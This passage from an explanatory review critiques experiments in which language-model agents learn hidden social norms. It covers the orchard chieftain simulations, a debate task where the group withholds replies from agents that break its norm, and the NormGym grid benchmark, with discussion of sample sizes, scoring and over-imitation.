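Each orchard run yields a percentage rather than a simple success or failure, and Sarkar and colleagues used the three runs to compute a standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differ. Three runs give a very rough estimate of it: if the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half the computed value to about six times as large. The averages are a little more informative. If three equally weighted runs average at least 90%, the worst must be at least 70%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. So if the 90% figure is an average of this kind, the newcomer with the module didn't settle on the wrong crop in any run of the rival-chieftains experiment.

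Comparing the two newcomers in a single condition is harder. Suppose the newcomer with the module succeeds in all three runs and the baseline newcomer fails in all three. If the module made no difference, the three successes would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. In two of the 20 possible arrangements, all three successes belong to the same newcomer, so a split this clean would happen by chance 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

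The evidence is stronger when the conditions are taken together. For example, if the experiment had nine conditions and all 27 runs succeeded, the cautious lower limit on the success rate would rise from 29% to 87%, assuming the same rate in each condition. The module's overall advantage is therefore probably real. Finer patterns are much less certain. The finding that a newcomer with one neighbour obeys the chieftain more when there are more crops, for instance, comes from a handful of conditions with three runs each.

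### Why more harvests do not mean more evidence

Counting harvests instead of runs would overstate the evidence, because harvests within a run are not independent. Three runs of ten harvests each would count as 30 observations, and 30 successes would give a lower limit of 88%. But the newcomer remembers what it did before, its neighbours respond to what it did, and both affect what it does next. In the sample transcript, Alice makes almost exactly the same speech in each of the last five steps and then picks a banana each time, so those five harvests are closer to one repeated decision than to five separate ones.

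Statisticians have a standard way of estimating how much a set of related observations is worth. If each run contains m harvests, r is the correlation between harvests in the same run, and there are n harvests altogether, they are worth about as much as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With three runs of ten harvests and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 3.3. Thirty harvests then provide little more information than three. Sarkar and colleagues don't state how many harvests they scored in each run, but the number makes little difference when the correlation is this high. Their scoring rule also pushes the correlation up. An agent whose behaviour has settled does much the same thing at every step, so by waiting for it to settle, the experimenters selected the part of the run where extra harvests are least informative.

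The remedy for this is to run the simulation more times, because correcting the error bars wouldn't be enough. Bowyer and colleagues simulated test questions that came in related groups, and found that with small samples even the usual correction for grouping produced unreliable intervals. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports 30 runs of a simulated technology forum that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The variation between runs is also worth reporting, because early chance events can lead a simulated group to different outcomes. Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups, for example, settled on a berry nobody wanted. The orchard's scripted neighbours make such divergence less likely, but the newcomer's own early choices could still have lasting effects.

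Cost may explain the small number of runs. Sarkar and colleagues report spending more than $300 on GPT-4 access, and every extra neighbour or chieftain multiplies the number of conditions to test.

### Copying neighbours or recognising a chieftain

Even with hundreds of runs, a compliance rate can show which source a newcomer learned from only if the two sources would lead it to act differently. The table lists some cases, including several that the orchard experiments didn't cover.

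| What the chieftain does | What the neighbours do | What the newcomer's harvest can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for apples | Pick apples and criticise other choices | Nothing about the source, because both lead to apples |
| Calls for apples | Pick bananas and criticise apple picking | Apples suggest learning from the chieftain, bananas from the neighbours (the ignored-chieftain experiment) |
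| Calls for apples | Pick various crops and criticise nobody | Whether the newcomer obeys an announcement that nobody supports |
| Makes no announcement | Pick bananas and criticise other choices | Whether the newcomer can learn from neighbours alone |
| Calls for apples, while a rival calls for plums | Pick apples and criticise other choices | Whether the newcomer obeys the wrong chieftain (the rival-chieftains experiment) |
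| Switches from apples to plums, after the neighbours have always obeyed | Have not yet harvested or spoken since the switch | Plums suggest that the newcomer recognises the chieftain, apples that it copies past harvests |

In the ignored-chieftain experiment, nobody else picks apples, so the baseline newcomer's apple picking probably comes from the chieftain's announcement. GPT-4 apparently gave that announcement more weight than the neighbours' behaviour and complaints combined. This might reflect a general tendency to defer to leaders or a reasonable reading of the instruction to "be a good citizen". Repeating the experiment with an instruction such as "get along with your neighbours" would help distinguish these explanations.

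The rival-chieftains experiment can't show that the newcomer with the module recognised an institution. A program could ignore every chieftain and complaint and follow a one-line rule: pick whatever most of its neighbours picked in the previous step. After the opening step, it would always pick apples in the rival-chieftains experiment and score 100%. In the ignored-chieftain experiment it would always pick bananas and score 0%, the best possible score there. It would also choose correctly in the one-neighbour condition, where the newcomer with the module goes wrong. The program would therefore match or beat the module in every condition without representing norms or authority.

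Adding chieftains doesn't rule this explanation out. The newcomer with the module scores at least 90% however many chieftains there are. This could mean that the Weighted Majority Algorithm handles extra rivals well, as its mistake limit suggests it should, but an agent that ignored chieftains would also be unaffected by their number.

A better test would wait until the newcomer's behaviour has settled, then have Ophilia, who has always called for apples, swap announcements with a rival who has always called for plums. If the newcomer had to choose before it heard from its neighbours or saw them harvest, it would switch to plums only if it recognised Ophilia's authority. The chieftains would still name the same two crops, so the newcomer couldn't succeed just by noticing that someone had mentioned a new one. The experimenters would have to score the first harvest after the swap, because by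 the next one the newcomer could copy its neighbours again.

### What scoring after behaviour settles leaves out

The orchard score excludes the period when the newcomer is learning. For example, one newcomer might make a single mistake at the start of a 20-step run, while another makes seven before it learns the norm. If scoring starts at the ninth step, both get 100%. Over the whole run, they would get 95% and 65%.

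One of the paper's main claims is that agents with the module identify the authoritative chieftain "more rapidly" than agents without it. The score can't support this because it begins after learning has finished. Sarkar and colleagues would have to report how many steps each newcomer took to settle in each condition, but they give only the overall range of four to eight. The experiment also doesn't test the mistake limit of the Weighted Majority Algorithm, because any extra mistakes that more chieftains caused would come early, before scoring starts.

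A real newcomer's early mistakes are often the most damaging, because someone who offends every colleague in the first week may not get the chance to behave perfectly later. The measures of competence and compliance that Hadfield and colleagues propose both count these early mistakes, but the orchard score gives them no weight.

Sarkar and colleagues also give no rule for deciding when behaviour has settled, so it is unclear where counting should begin. The starting point hardly matters for an agent that picks apples every time, but if an agent alternates between crops, as the baseline newcomer may do when it "fails to converge", its score could depend heavily on the starting point, as Anthony's does. A short run could also leave little to score. The sample transcript has only eight steps, and in a run of that length a newcomer that settled after four steps would leave four harvests to score,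 while one that took eight would leave none.

Sarkar and colleagues also write that the module leads to better outcomes for the whole group. The simulation doesn't model the benefit of growing a single crop, so they infer this from the newcomer's conformity. The inference would hold if the villagers were right about what to grow.

### Conditions the orchard did not vary

The neighbours in both experiments are unanimous, which makes the newcomer's task unusually easy. Real groups are often split. If three of five neighbours followed Ophilia, two followed a rival, and each faction criticised the other, a newcomer couldn't avoid all criticism. It would have to decide whether the village had one norm with some dissenters, two factions with a norm each, or no settled norm. Compliance would need to be measured against a different standard in each case. According to Hadfield and Weingast, people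 most need an identifiable institution when they disagree, so a divided village would also be a more natural place to test whether the newcomer can recognise one.

The rules don't appear to change during a run either, so a newcomer could do well by settling on a crop and never reconsidering. If the villagers began obeying a rival instead of Ophilia halfway through, the module would have to undo what it had learned. Because each mistake halves a weight, ten rounds in which Ophilia was right and the rival wrong would leave the rival with about a thousandth of Ophilia's weight. It would take ten more rounds with the results reversed to bring them level. A method that learns quickly in a stable village may therefore adapt slowly to a change of leadership, especially if the old leader was in charge for a long time.

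Most importantly, the neighbours always enforce what they practise, so the score can't show whether a newcomer learns from criticism or merely copies them. The experimenters could have added a village where everyone picks bananas but nobody minds what the newcomer picks. A competent newcomer would feel free to pick any crop there. In another village, the neighbours could pick various crops but all object to apples, and a competent newcomer would avoid only apples. Wynn and colleagues introduced a version of this contrast in a later experiment, where some members of the group have habits that the others don't enforce.

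## The debate experiment: a group that answers only those who follow its hidden norm

Wynn and colleagues put their newcomer into a group with no chieftains. Nobody announces a rule or tells the newcomer which rule it has broken. The other members won't discuss the task with anyone who breaks the rule.

The agents debate hard multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. For each question, every agent gives an answer, reads the others' reasoning and revises its answer over several rounds. Two background agents, both using OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, know the norm and follow it. The newcomer uses Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the background agents share their reasoning with it. Otherwise, each replies "No response."

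Unlike the newcomer in the orchard, this newcomer therefore benefits from learning the norm. The background agents' reasoning makes the newcomer's answers more accurate, and most of the improvement comes within three rounds.

### Watching and taking part

Each group has one norm from a list of 48 arbitrary ones. One norm requires every message to include a lightning-bolt emoji. Another requires members to replace every "and" with the invented word "drendal". Thirty-eight of the norms are formatting rules that software can check, many of them modelled on an existing test of whether language models follow instructions. The other ten use invented words.

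A run lasts 50 questions. In each round the newcomer either watches the background agents or takes part. On the first question it watches until the final round, when it always takes part. The chance of watching then falls quickly and reaches zero by the last question. Wynn and colleagues also tried a slower, steady decline and got broadly the same results.

The compliance rate covers the newcomer's messages from the start of the run, including those from rounds in which it was only watching. Slow learning therefore lowers this rate, but not the orchard score.

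### How much a newcomer can learn from silence

A newcomer learns very little from silence alone. Suppose it had the list of 48 norms, thought them all equally likely, and sent a message that satisfied exactly one. If nobody answered, it could rule out that norm and would have 47 left. It would learn far more by watching the others. If a background agent's message satisfied six of the norms, the newcomer could rule out the other 42 at once. The real newcomer has no list, so it may also wonder whether the others are ignoring it because its answer was wrong.

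But silence becomes useful once the newcomer has narrowed down the possibilities by watching. Suppose the members always use a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and the group enforces only one of these. The newcomer could send a message with just the lightning bolt and the star. A reply would mean that the norm was one of those two, and silence would mean that it was one of the others. A second message with just one of the two remaining candidates would identify the norm. The newcomer sends at least 50 messages in a run, so it has plenty of chances to do this.

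None of the agents that Wynn and colleagues built plans such tests. Each tries to make every message fit its current best guess about the norm, which is a sensible way to get an immediate answer but a slow way to find out which parts of the guess are wrong.

Other research suggests that models respond less often to vaguer sanctions. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed models in simulated group chats with unstated norms. The models backed down after 80.4% of direct callouts but only 61.4% of mocking ones. An apology counted as backing down, so backing down doesn't show that the models understood what they had done wrong.

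### The newcomer with only a memory

The simplest newcomer in the debate has no normative module. Its prompt contains the questions from its last ten debates, the messages it sent and the replies it received. It rarely follows the norm, and its accuracy stalls below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a component devoted to norms, not just a memory of past interactions.

Besides exclusion from the debate, the strict message format or the clutter of ten remembered debates may be lowering this newcomer's accuracy. A newcomer that nobody answers should do about as well as it would alone, and *T5Gemma 2* (2025), a report on a related family of models, gives Gemma-3 4B's unaided score on MMLU-Pro as 40.9%. The two tests probably used different prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

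A more serious problem is that nobody tells this newcomer that a norm exists. Its instructions are to debate with the others and, if they seem unwilling, to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue". An agent that followed this advice would probably become friendlier or ask the others a question, and would have little reason to start adding lightning bolts. The newcomers with modules get much stronger hints. The prompts for three of the four modules mention a hidden norm or criterion, and the fourth module includes an instruction to match the patterns in the group's messages.

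Such a hint can make a large difference by itself. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) asked eight models to write the next message in group chats whose members followed an unstated norm. On average, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the chats, and in 46.1% when the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might be relevant. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 47 percentage points, while some models gained nothing and one did worse. Adding the same sentence to the memory-only newcomer's prompt would show how much of the modules' advantage comes from the hint.

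The newcomer's small size is less likely to explain the failure. Wynn and colleagues also ran the memory-only version with Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic, and it also mostly failed to follow the norms. But Sonnet wasn't given a hint either, and it presumably needed GPT-5-nano's help less.

### Four modules that edit the newcomer's messages

In the other versions, Gemma-3 4B drafts a message and a normative module edits it before the group sees it. The module can run on a different model from the newcomer. Sarkar and colleagues' 2024 module would be no use here, because it works by comparing chieftains. The four new ones work from transcripts:

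| Module | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Transcripts of the background agents' debates | An edited message that matches the transcripts, without any stated rule |
| Infer + Edit | The same kind of transcripts and some of its earlier guesses | A one- or two-sentence statement of the norm, then a message edited to fit it |
| Theory of Mind | Messages from the background agents and the newcomer, and its beliefs from the last ten debates | A belief about the norm, an estimate of what each background agent believes, a rule that combines them, then an edited message |
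| Contrastive | Transcripts of compliant debates, the newcomer's rejected messages and its previous guess | A rule that separates the accepted messages from the rejected ones, then an edited message |

Direct Edit does best, following the norm 61.4% of the time on average. It works from examples of compliant conversation and doesn't use the group's refusals to answer. This is awkward for an experiment about social sanctions, because a module can score well without learning from them.

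The model inside the module matters at least as much. Across the modules, Google's Gemma 4 31B averages 68.5%, compared with 35.8% for Qwen3 8B, a smaller model from Alibaba, and 34.5% for GPT-5-nano. The difference is greatest for Infer + Edit, which scores 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but 11.9% with GPT-5-nano and 5.9% with Qwen3 8B. If this module states the wrong rule, it edits every message to follow that rule.

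More elaborate reasoning about other minds didn't clearly help. In a smaller test with Qwen3 8B and six norms, the Theory of Mind module scored 20.0%. Adding estimates of what the background agents thought about the newcomer raised this to 21.1%, and adding confidence ratings instead raised it to 20.9%. With one run per norm, the test couldn't reliably detect differences this small.

Some of the modules' instructions also conflicted with the norms. Wynn and colleagues told the Theory of Mind module to ignore differences in length, although two of the norms set a maximum length. They told the Contrastive module to write plain text with "no special characters", although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. A module that failed on these norms may have inferred the rule, or been able to infer it, but followed its instructions instead.

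### Why an average hides so much

Some kinds of norm are much easier to follow than others. The categories in this table overlap slightly, and the rates are averages across modules and models:

| Kind of norm | Example | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local edit | Include a check mark | 60.8% |
| Invented word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | About 45% |
| Minimum count | Use "result" at least twice | 41.8% |
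| Control of the whole message | Write fewer than 30 words | 31.7% |
| Substitution | Replace "and" with "drendal" | 30.1% |
| Exact count | Use "true" exactly twice | 17.2% |

An editor can satisfy a local norm with a single insertion, but to satisfy a substitution norm it must make every required replacement. If a message contains twelve "and"s and the editor replaces each with a probability of 95%, it replaces them all only 54% of the time. Low scores on substitution norms may therefore come from missed replacements, even when the editor has the correct rule.

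Models often miss exact counts even when they know the rule. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), six models received an explicit instruction to use a keyword exactly once. They complied 77.4% of the time with the clearest wording and 44.3% with the worst. Those were different models doing a different task, but the comparison suggests that difficulty carrying out the rule explains part of the 17.2%, though probably not all of it. Giving each module the norm outright, as Li and colleagues did in one condition, would show how much.

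Compliance can differ sharply between norms that are almost the same. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit begins messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when the norm requires it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm requires that instead. The Contrastive module, also with Qwen3 8B, includes a star symbol 79.2% of the time when required, but never includes a required star emoji. Wynn and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how the model divides text into units, which templates it already knows, or what it happened to see in the transcripts.

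The plain-text instruction could explain the result for stars, since a model might treat a star symbol as ordinary text but remove an emoji. Or the module may have settled on a wrong rule early and kept it for the whole run, which would also explain why Contrastive so often scores exactly zero. Neither explanation fits "zorbax", because Direct Edit has no plain-text instruction and no stated rule that it could have kept. If each score comes from a single run, chance may explain much of the difference.

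An average compliance rate does not show these differences. The mean of the two star scores is about 40%, which does not describe either one. An agent with that average might follow each norm in 40% of its messages, or it might follow 40% of the norms always and the rest never. The first agent would get some help from every group, while the second would be a full member of some groups and permanently excluded from others.

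The average also depends on which norms are included. Wynn and colleagues list 48 norms, but their full results include 23 more. The simple average is 36% for the listed norms and 26% for all 71. The extra norms may not be harder, though. One phrase, "As an AI language model", appears in the results under two labels, with scores of 31% and 0%, which suggests some of the extra figures come from different or incomplete runs.

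### Habits that the group does not enforce

To test whether the newcomer can tell a norm from a habit, Wynn and colleagues gave the background agents extra behaviours from the same list. For example, the group might enforce the lightning bolt while individual members also used stars or the word "side". Omitting these extra habits had no consequences. Over-imitation is measured as the percentage of interactions in which the newcomer copies at least one of them.

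The newcomers that most often followed the norm also over-imitated the most. Theory of Mind and Contrastive, which compare the newcomer's messages with the group's, reduced the copying somewhat. Many newcomers copied habits more often than they followed the norm. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate behaviour without working out which parts of it the group enforces.

The copying rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Direct Edit is instructed to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so it is following instructions when it copies a star. The measure also gives habits more chances to count. If a newcomer copied each of three habits and one norm independently, with a probability of 40% each, it would follow the norm 40% of the time but over-imitate, by copying at least one habit, 78% of the time. And when including a star has no downside,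 an agent that is unsure of the rule has good reason to include one in case the rule requires it.

The rules that the modules wrote down are better evidence because they show what the agents inferred. In one run the norm was to use a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish". It also gave them separate purposes, such as using stars for secondary points in lists. In another run the norm was to use a star, but the Contrastive module wrote that every response must include "velmish" and left out the star. Both modules had recorded habits as if they were rules. More accurate descriptions of the norm didn't reliably come with less copying.

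Part of the problem is that the Theory of Mind module receives the background agents' messages pooled together, without the speakers' names. A person who noticed that only one colleague ever used stars would probably dismiss it as a quirk, but the module can't identify who used them. If only one agent had the habit, though, the module could still have detected that some messages contained no star.

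The result may not extend to stronger models. Jacniacki and Bilski found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often after their first mistake if they had already seen more examples of members following it. Four open-weight models did not show this pattern. When Li and colleagues added an unenforced habit to a different kind of simulated community, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook it for the norm, although it did worse on two of the eight norms.

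### Making the habits expensive

If a newcomer copies habits only because doing so has no drawback, it should stop when they leave too little room for its answer. Wynn and colleagues tested this by capping the newcomer's messages at 200 words and giving the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. A sonnet is about 110 words long, so a newcomer that opened with one would have fewer than 100 left for the norm and the exam question.

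Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by over 50% under every module. The combinations that had over-imitated most in the earlier test tended to have the largest drops, and Wynn and colleagues infer that these combinations kept copying. Comparing the copying rates with and without the limit would have tested this more directly.

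The two falls are connected, because a newcomer that breaks the norm loses access to the background agents' reasoning. Its accuracy would therefore drop even if the limit did not affect how well it could answer.

Shorter answers can also be worse. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that accuracy on MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions closely tracked the length of a model's reasoning, including when the prompt set a word limit. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), cutting the average answer from 220 words to 120 lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 7.5 percentage points. But the effect is often small for models such as Gemma-3 4B that don't rely on long chains of reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that the performance of such models stayed fairly stable under limits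 that made reasoning models much worse.

The limit alone therefore probably accounts for a few points of lost accuracy, not half of it. It may not have been new either, since the newcomer's standard prompt, as Wynn and colleagues print it, already asks for fewer than 200 words.

If the software cuts messages off at 200 words, a newcomer that copies the sonnet habit will run out of space for the required "(end)". Its norm-following score would then fall even though it had learned the norm. Copying the sonnet would still be a mistake, but one of priorities rather than ignorance of what the group enforces.

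Six of the ten wordy habits are ways of setting out reasoning, such as a list of at least twelve numbered steps, and are less pointless than a sonnet. A newcomer might reasonably copy them from agents that are better at the exam. Testing the word limit without the wordy habits, and the habits without the limit, would help to separate these explanations.

### How children decide what to copy

Wynn and colleagues contrast their models with children, who over-imitate selectively. They cite a 2016 experiment by Stefanie Keupp and other psychologists, which found that preschoolers copy useless actions less when copying has a high material cost. Children also seem to regard some of these actions as norms. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which a puppet leaves out the useless step and children often criticise it for making a mistake.

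Children are also less likely to copy a group when one of its members acts differently. Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017), in *Selective copying of the majority*, showed children aged four to six a video of four people getting a sticker out of a puzzle box. Some of the four first slid a door open and shut twice, which did nothing to release the sticker. When all four did this, 86% of the children copied it on their first try. That fell to 41% when three did it and to 14% when one did, which was about the same as among children who had seen no video.

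People don't always copy so selectively. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied useless actions at high rates, and describes this as consistent with indiscriminate copying. Schleihauf, Hoehl and Nielsen (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, found that children copied a helpful person and a wrongdoer equally at first and preferred the helpful one only after learning that the task had more than one solution.

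The children, unlike the models, could also see that sliding the door did nothing to release the sticker, so they could skip that step and still succeed. In the debate, the lightning bolt and the star are equally useless, so an agent that dropped whatever seemed pointless would drop the norm too. A fairer comparison would show children two equally useless actions and have the group ignore anyone who left out one of them.

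## NormGym: learning a hidden norm from what others do and what is punished

The debate newcomer could tell from the silence that something was wrong, but not what. Sanctions are much clearer in NormGym, Li and colleagues' benchmark. When an agent breaks the norm, a red X that everyone can see appears on it for one step.

The six to ten agents walk around a grid that represents a café or another public place. Each has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving through a door, and at every step it moves one cell or waits. Walls block movement, but a move that the norm forbids still goes through, so the newcomer can't learn the norm by finding out which moves are possible.

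The model under test controls only the newcomer. Scripts control the other agents, and during the learning phase all but one of them follow the norm. That one always takes the shortest path to its goal, so the newcomer may see another agent receive an X.

NormGym has 50 arbitrary norms in four families. Some depend on an agent's shirt colour, which indicates its social group, one of three.

| Family | Number of norms | Example | What makes a move acceptable |
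|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door | Where the agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two consecutive turns | When or how the agent moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the right of the counter, then runs straight back | Where the others are standing |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave through the left door, green through the bottom door and blue through the right door | Who is entitled to what |

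### The rule, the sanction and the reward

Formally, each norm n is a function that classifies every move:

w(s, a, s′) = 1 if the move is permissible under n, and 0 if it is not

Here, s is the situation before the move, a is what all the agents do, and s′ is the situation afterwards. For the norm against the left door, w is 0 only when the agent steps into that door. The sanction signal is ω = 1 − w, so an agent is sanctioned for every violation and for nothing else. The newcomer can observe s, a, s′ and everyone's ω, but not n.

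The newcomer's reward for a step is

R = task reward − λω

with λ set at 20. Each goal earns 10 points, each step costs 0.1 and each collision costs 5. A single violation therefore cancels the reward for both goals. The language models don't train on these rewards, but their prompt lists them.

In NormGym, Li and colleagues arrange the tests so that the shortest route to the newcomer's goals breaks the norm. For example, if the norm forbids the bottom door, the newcomer may have to sit right next to it before leaving. Following the norm therefore usually means a detour or a delay, whereas the orchard newcomer had nothing to gain by ignoring its neighbours.

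The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it chooses an action and writes down its best guess about the norm, with a confidence rating. Li and colleagues then test the newcomer on three new visits to the café and three visits to a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. It has to rely on its last guess during these visits and can't revise it. With 50 norms, that makes 300 tests per model. The unfamiliar places help distinguish a newcomer that has learned a norm such as "nobody uses the left door", which it can apply in the library, from one that has only learned a safe route through the café.

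### One violation spoils the whole visit

The main score is joint success. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both goals and never breaks the norm:

joint success = 1 if both goals are complete and Σω = 0, and 0 otherwise

This is much stricter than a compliance rate, because small risks add up over a visit. If each of a newcomer's 20 moves has an independent 95% chance of complying, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its visits are free of violations. For 90% of its visits to be free of violations, each move would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

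Violations are rarely independent, which makes a compliance rate even harder to interpret. A newcomer that always leaves through the forbidden door after 19 harmless moves also complies 95% of the time, but every visit ends in a violation. Another newcomer might follow the norm on 19 visits and break it with every move on the twentieth. Its compliance rate and its share of visits without a violation are both 95%. The compliance rate doesn't distinguish an agent that has never understood the norm from one that follows it on nearly every visit.

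Joint success also requires the newcomer to finish its task, because an agent can avoid most violations by standing still. Li and colleagues saw similar behavior when they trained small neural networks from scratch, one for each norm. Without penalties, the simpler type of network reached both goals in every café test, but its joint success was only 6.7%. With penalties for violations and collisions, its task success, which gives half credit for reaching one goal, fell to 10.7%, while joint success rose only to 8.0%. It now waited on more than half its steps and never moved in about a fifth of the tests, so it could have scored well on compliance alone.

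Like the orchard score, joint success ignores mistakes during the learning phase.

### Finding the norm and following it

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best, but it still failed almost half the tests:

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

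Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Navigation was not the main problem for the stronger models. Opus 5's task success was 95.7%, so in at least 36% of the café tests it completed both goals but broke the norm.

The last row of the table separates failures to discover the norm from failures that occur even when the norm is known. A scripted planner that knows the norm passes every test, so a perfect score is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol loses 9.3 points even when it knows the norm, because it makes mistakes in applying it or in reaching its goals. It loses another 46.7 points when it has to discover the norm itself, so most of its difficulty is in discovery.

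The contrast is greatest for queues. In the café, Sol passes 91.7% of the coordination tests when told the required shape of the queue, but 20.8% when not told. Opus 5 passes 66.7% without being told, although it does worse than Sol on allocation norms. Li and colleagues ran the informed condition only with Sol, so this comparison can't be made for the other models.

Opus 5's overall lead is also less certain than it would be with 150 independent tests, because the three café tests of each norm use the same frozen belief and will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 150 tests are worth only 50 independent ones, and the margin of error on Opus 5's score is about 14 percentage points either way, which is larger than its 11-point lead over Sol. The gain from telling Sol the norm is far too large to be due to chance, even in that case.

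Human participants reached 88%, but Li and colleagues counted only the best performance on each norm, because they wanted to check that people could solve the tests. Fifty people tried two norms each, from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The average across all participants could be anywhere from about 22%, if everyone but the best performer on each norm scored zero, to 88%, if everyone matched the best. The study therefore doesn't show whether a typical person would beat Opus 5.

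All three companies have since released newer models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, reports the release of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces two successors to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) discuss Google's Gemini 4 Neon in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Opus 5 scored 51 points on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, when the two leading models had 53. But general ability may be a poor guide here, since GPT-5.6 Sol was only four points behind Opus 5 on the same index and the two differ greatly on queues.

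### Learning from one's own mistakes and other people's

A newcomer in NormGym can learn from its own violations, other agents' violations, and other agents' acceptable moves. To compare these sources, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score how well every written belief matched the true norm, from 1 to 7. Thirty people reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with about 70% of them.

Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after acceptable moves. The stronger models made most of their progress in the first 50 steps. After that, the accuracy of their beliefs stayed roughly the same, even though the newcomers kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

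The prompts may partly explain why the models learn more from their own mistakes than from other agents'. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt states this in text. The newcomer's memory then marks the violation and keeps up to five older ones after they drop out of its ten-step history. When another agent breaks the norm, the only sign is a small red X in the picture, and the written memory doesn't record it. A person given the same information would probably also learn more from their own mistakes. Testing the models with all sanctions described in the same way would show how much of the difference remains.

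It is also partly reasonable for a newcomer to respond weakly to acceptable moves. It sees hundreds of them, and most would be just as likely under any norm. For example, watching an agent walk across an empty floor doesn't show which door people may use. Even an ideal learner would change its beliefs very little after each move, but the small changes should add up.

### What 173 unpunished moves should have shown

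In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed at step 40 that agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in a different social group. By step 96, it had seen other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it kept the belief until it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

Since NormGym punishes every violation, a single unpunished move was enough to refute this belief. Sol might have suspected that enforcement was patchy, as it is in most human groups. Bayes' rule shows how much difference that would make:

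odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the belief is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose the norm existed but the group punished only 5% of violations, each independently of the others. The probability that 173 violations in a row would go unpunished is 0.95¹⁷³, or about 0.00014. If the norm didn't exist, the probability would be 1, because nobody would punish these moves for breaking it. A newcomer that began 90% sure that the norm existed should therefore lower its odds from 9 to 1 to about 0.0013 to 1, a probability of roughly 0.1%.

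The result does depend on how rare punishment is:

| Share of violations that the group punishes | Probability of 173 unpunished violations | Belief that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.00014 | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.030 | 21% |
| 1% | 0.18 | 61% |

A newcomer could therefore keep the belief only if it thought the group hardly ever enforced its norms. The calculation also understates the evidence against the belief, because it counts only the missing punishments. People who know a norm mostly avoid breaking it, so the others' moves were themselves evidence against the belief.

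The prompt's treatment of sanctions explains Sol's failure less well here, because Sol's belief was about positions and it received everyone's position in writing at every step. It only had to check the hypothesis it already had, without thinking of a new one.

A mistaken belief that something is prohibited is particularly hard to correct, because a newcomer that holds it will avoid the act. The newcomer then goes unpunished, which seems to confirm the belief. To discover the mistake, it has to watch others or break the supposed rule on purpose.

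Language models have a similar weakness in simpler games. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fitted a hidden rule and let them propose further triples to test. The models tended to propose triples that fitted their current guess, and such tests rarely reveal that a guess is too narrow. A model that suspects the rule is "increasing even numbers" will never discover that it is "increasing numbers" by trying only even ones. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) also found that models were more likely to fail if they mostly ran tests that fitted their current guess.

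Prompts that encouraged the models to consider opposites or alternative rules helped. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the discovery rate rose from 42% to 56% among models that reason at length before answering. A failed test in the number game carries no penalty, but deliberately breaking a suspected norm in NormGym could lose the newcomer 20 points, so it is sensible to avoid it. Watching the other agents carries no penalty either, so it is odd that Sol got so little from it. The NormGym prompt doesn't ask the newcomer to look for counterexamples in other agents' behaviour, and adding that request would be an easy experiment.

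### A learner that infers rules from restraint

Programs can learn norms by watching. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems*, built one that uses Bayes' rule and no language model. The learner assumes that everyone else follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. It then considers each possible rule and asks how likely the others' behaviour would be if that rule held:

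P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

To calculate the middle term, the learner estimates the value Q of each action to the other agent, including what the agent would lose by breaking the rule. It assumes that agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q), so they usually do what is best for them, but not always.

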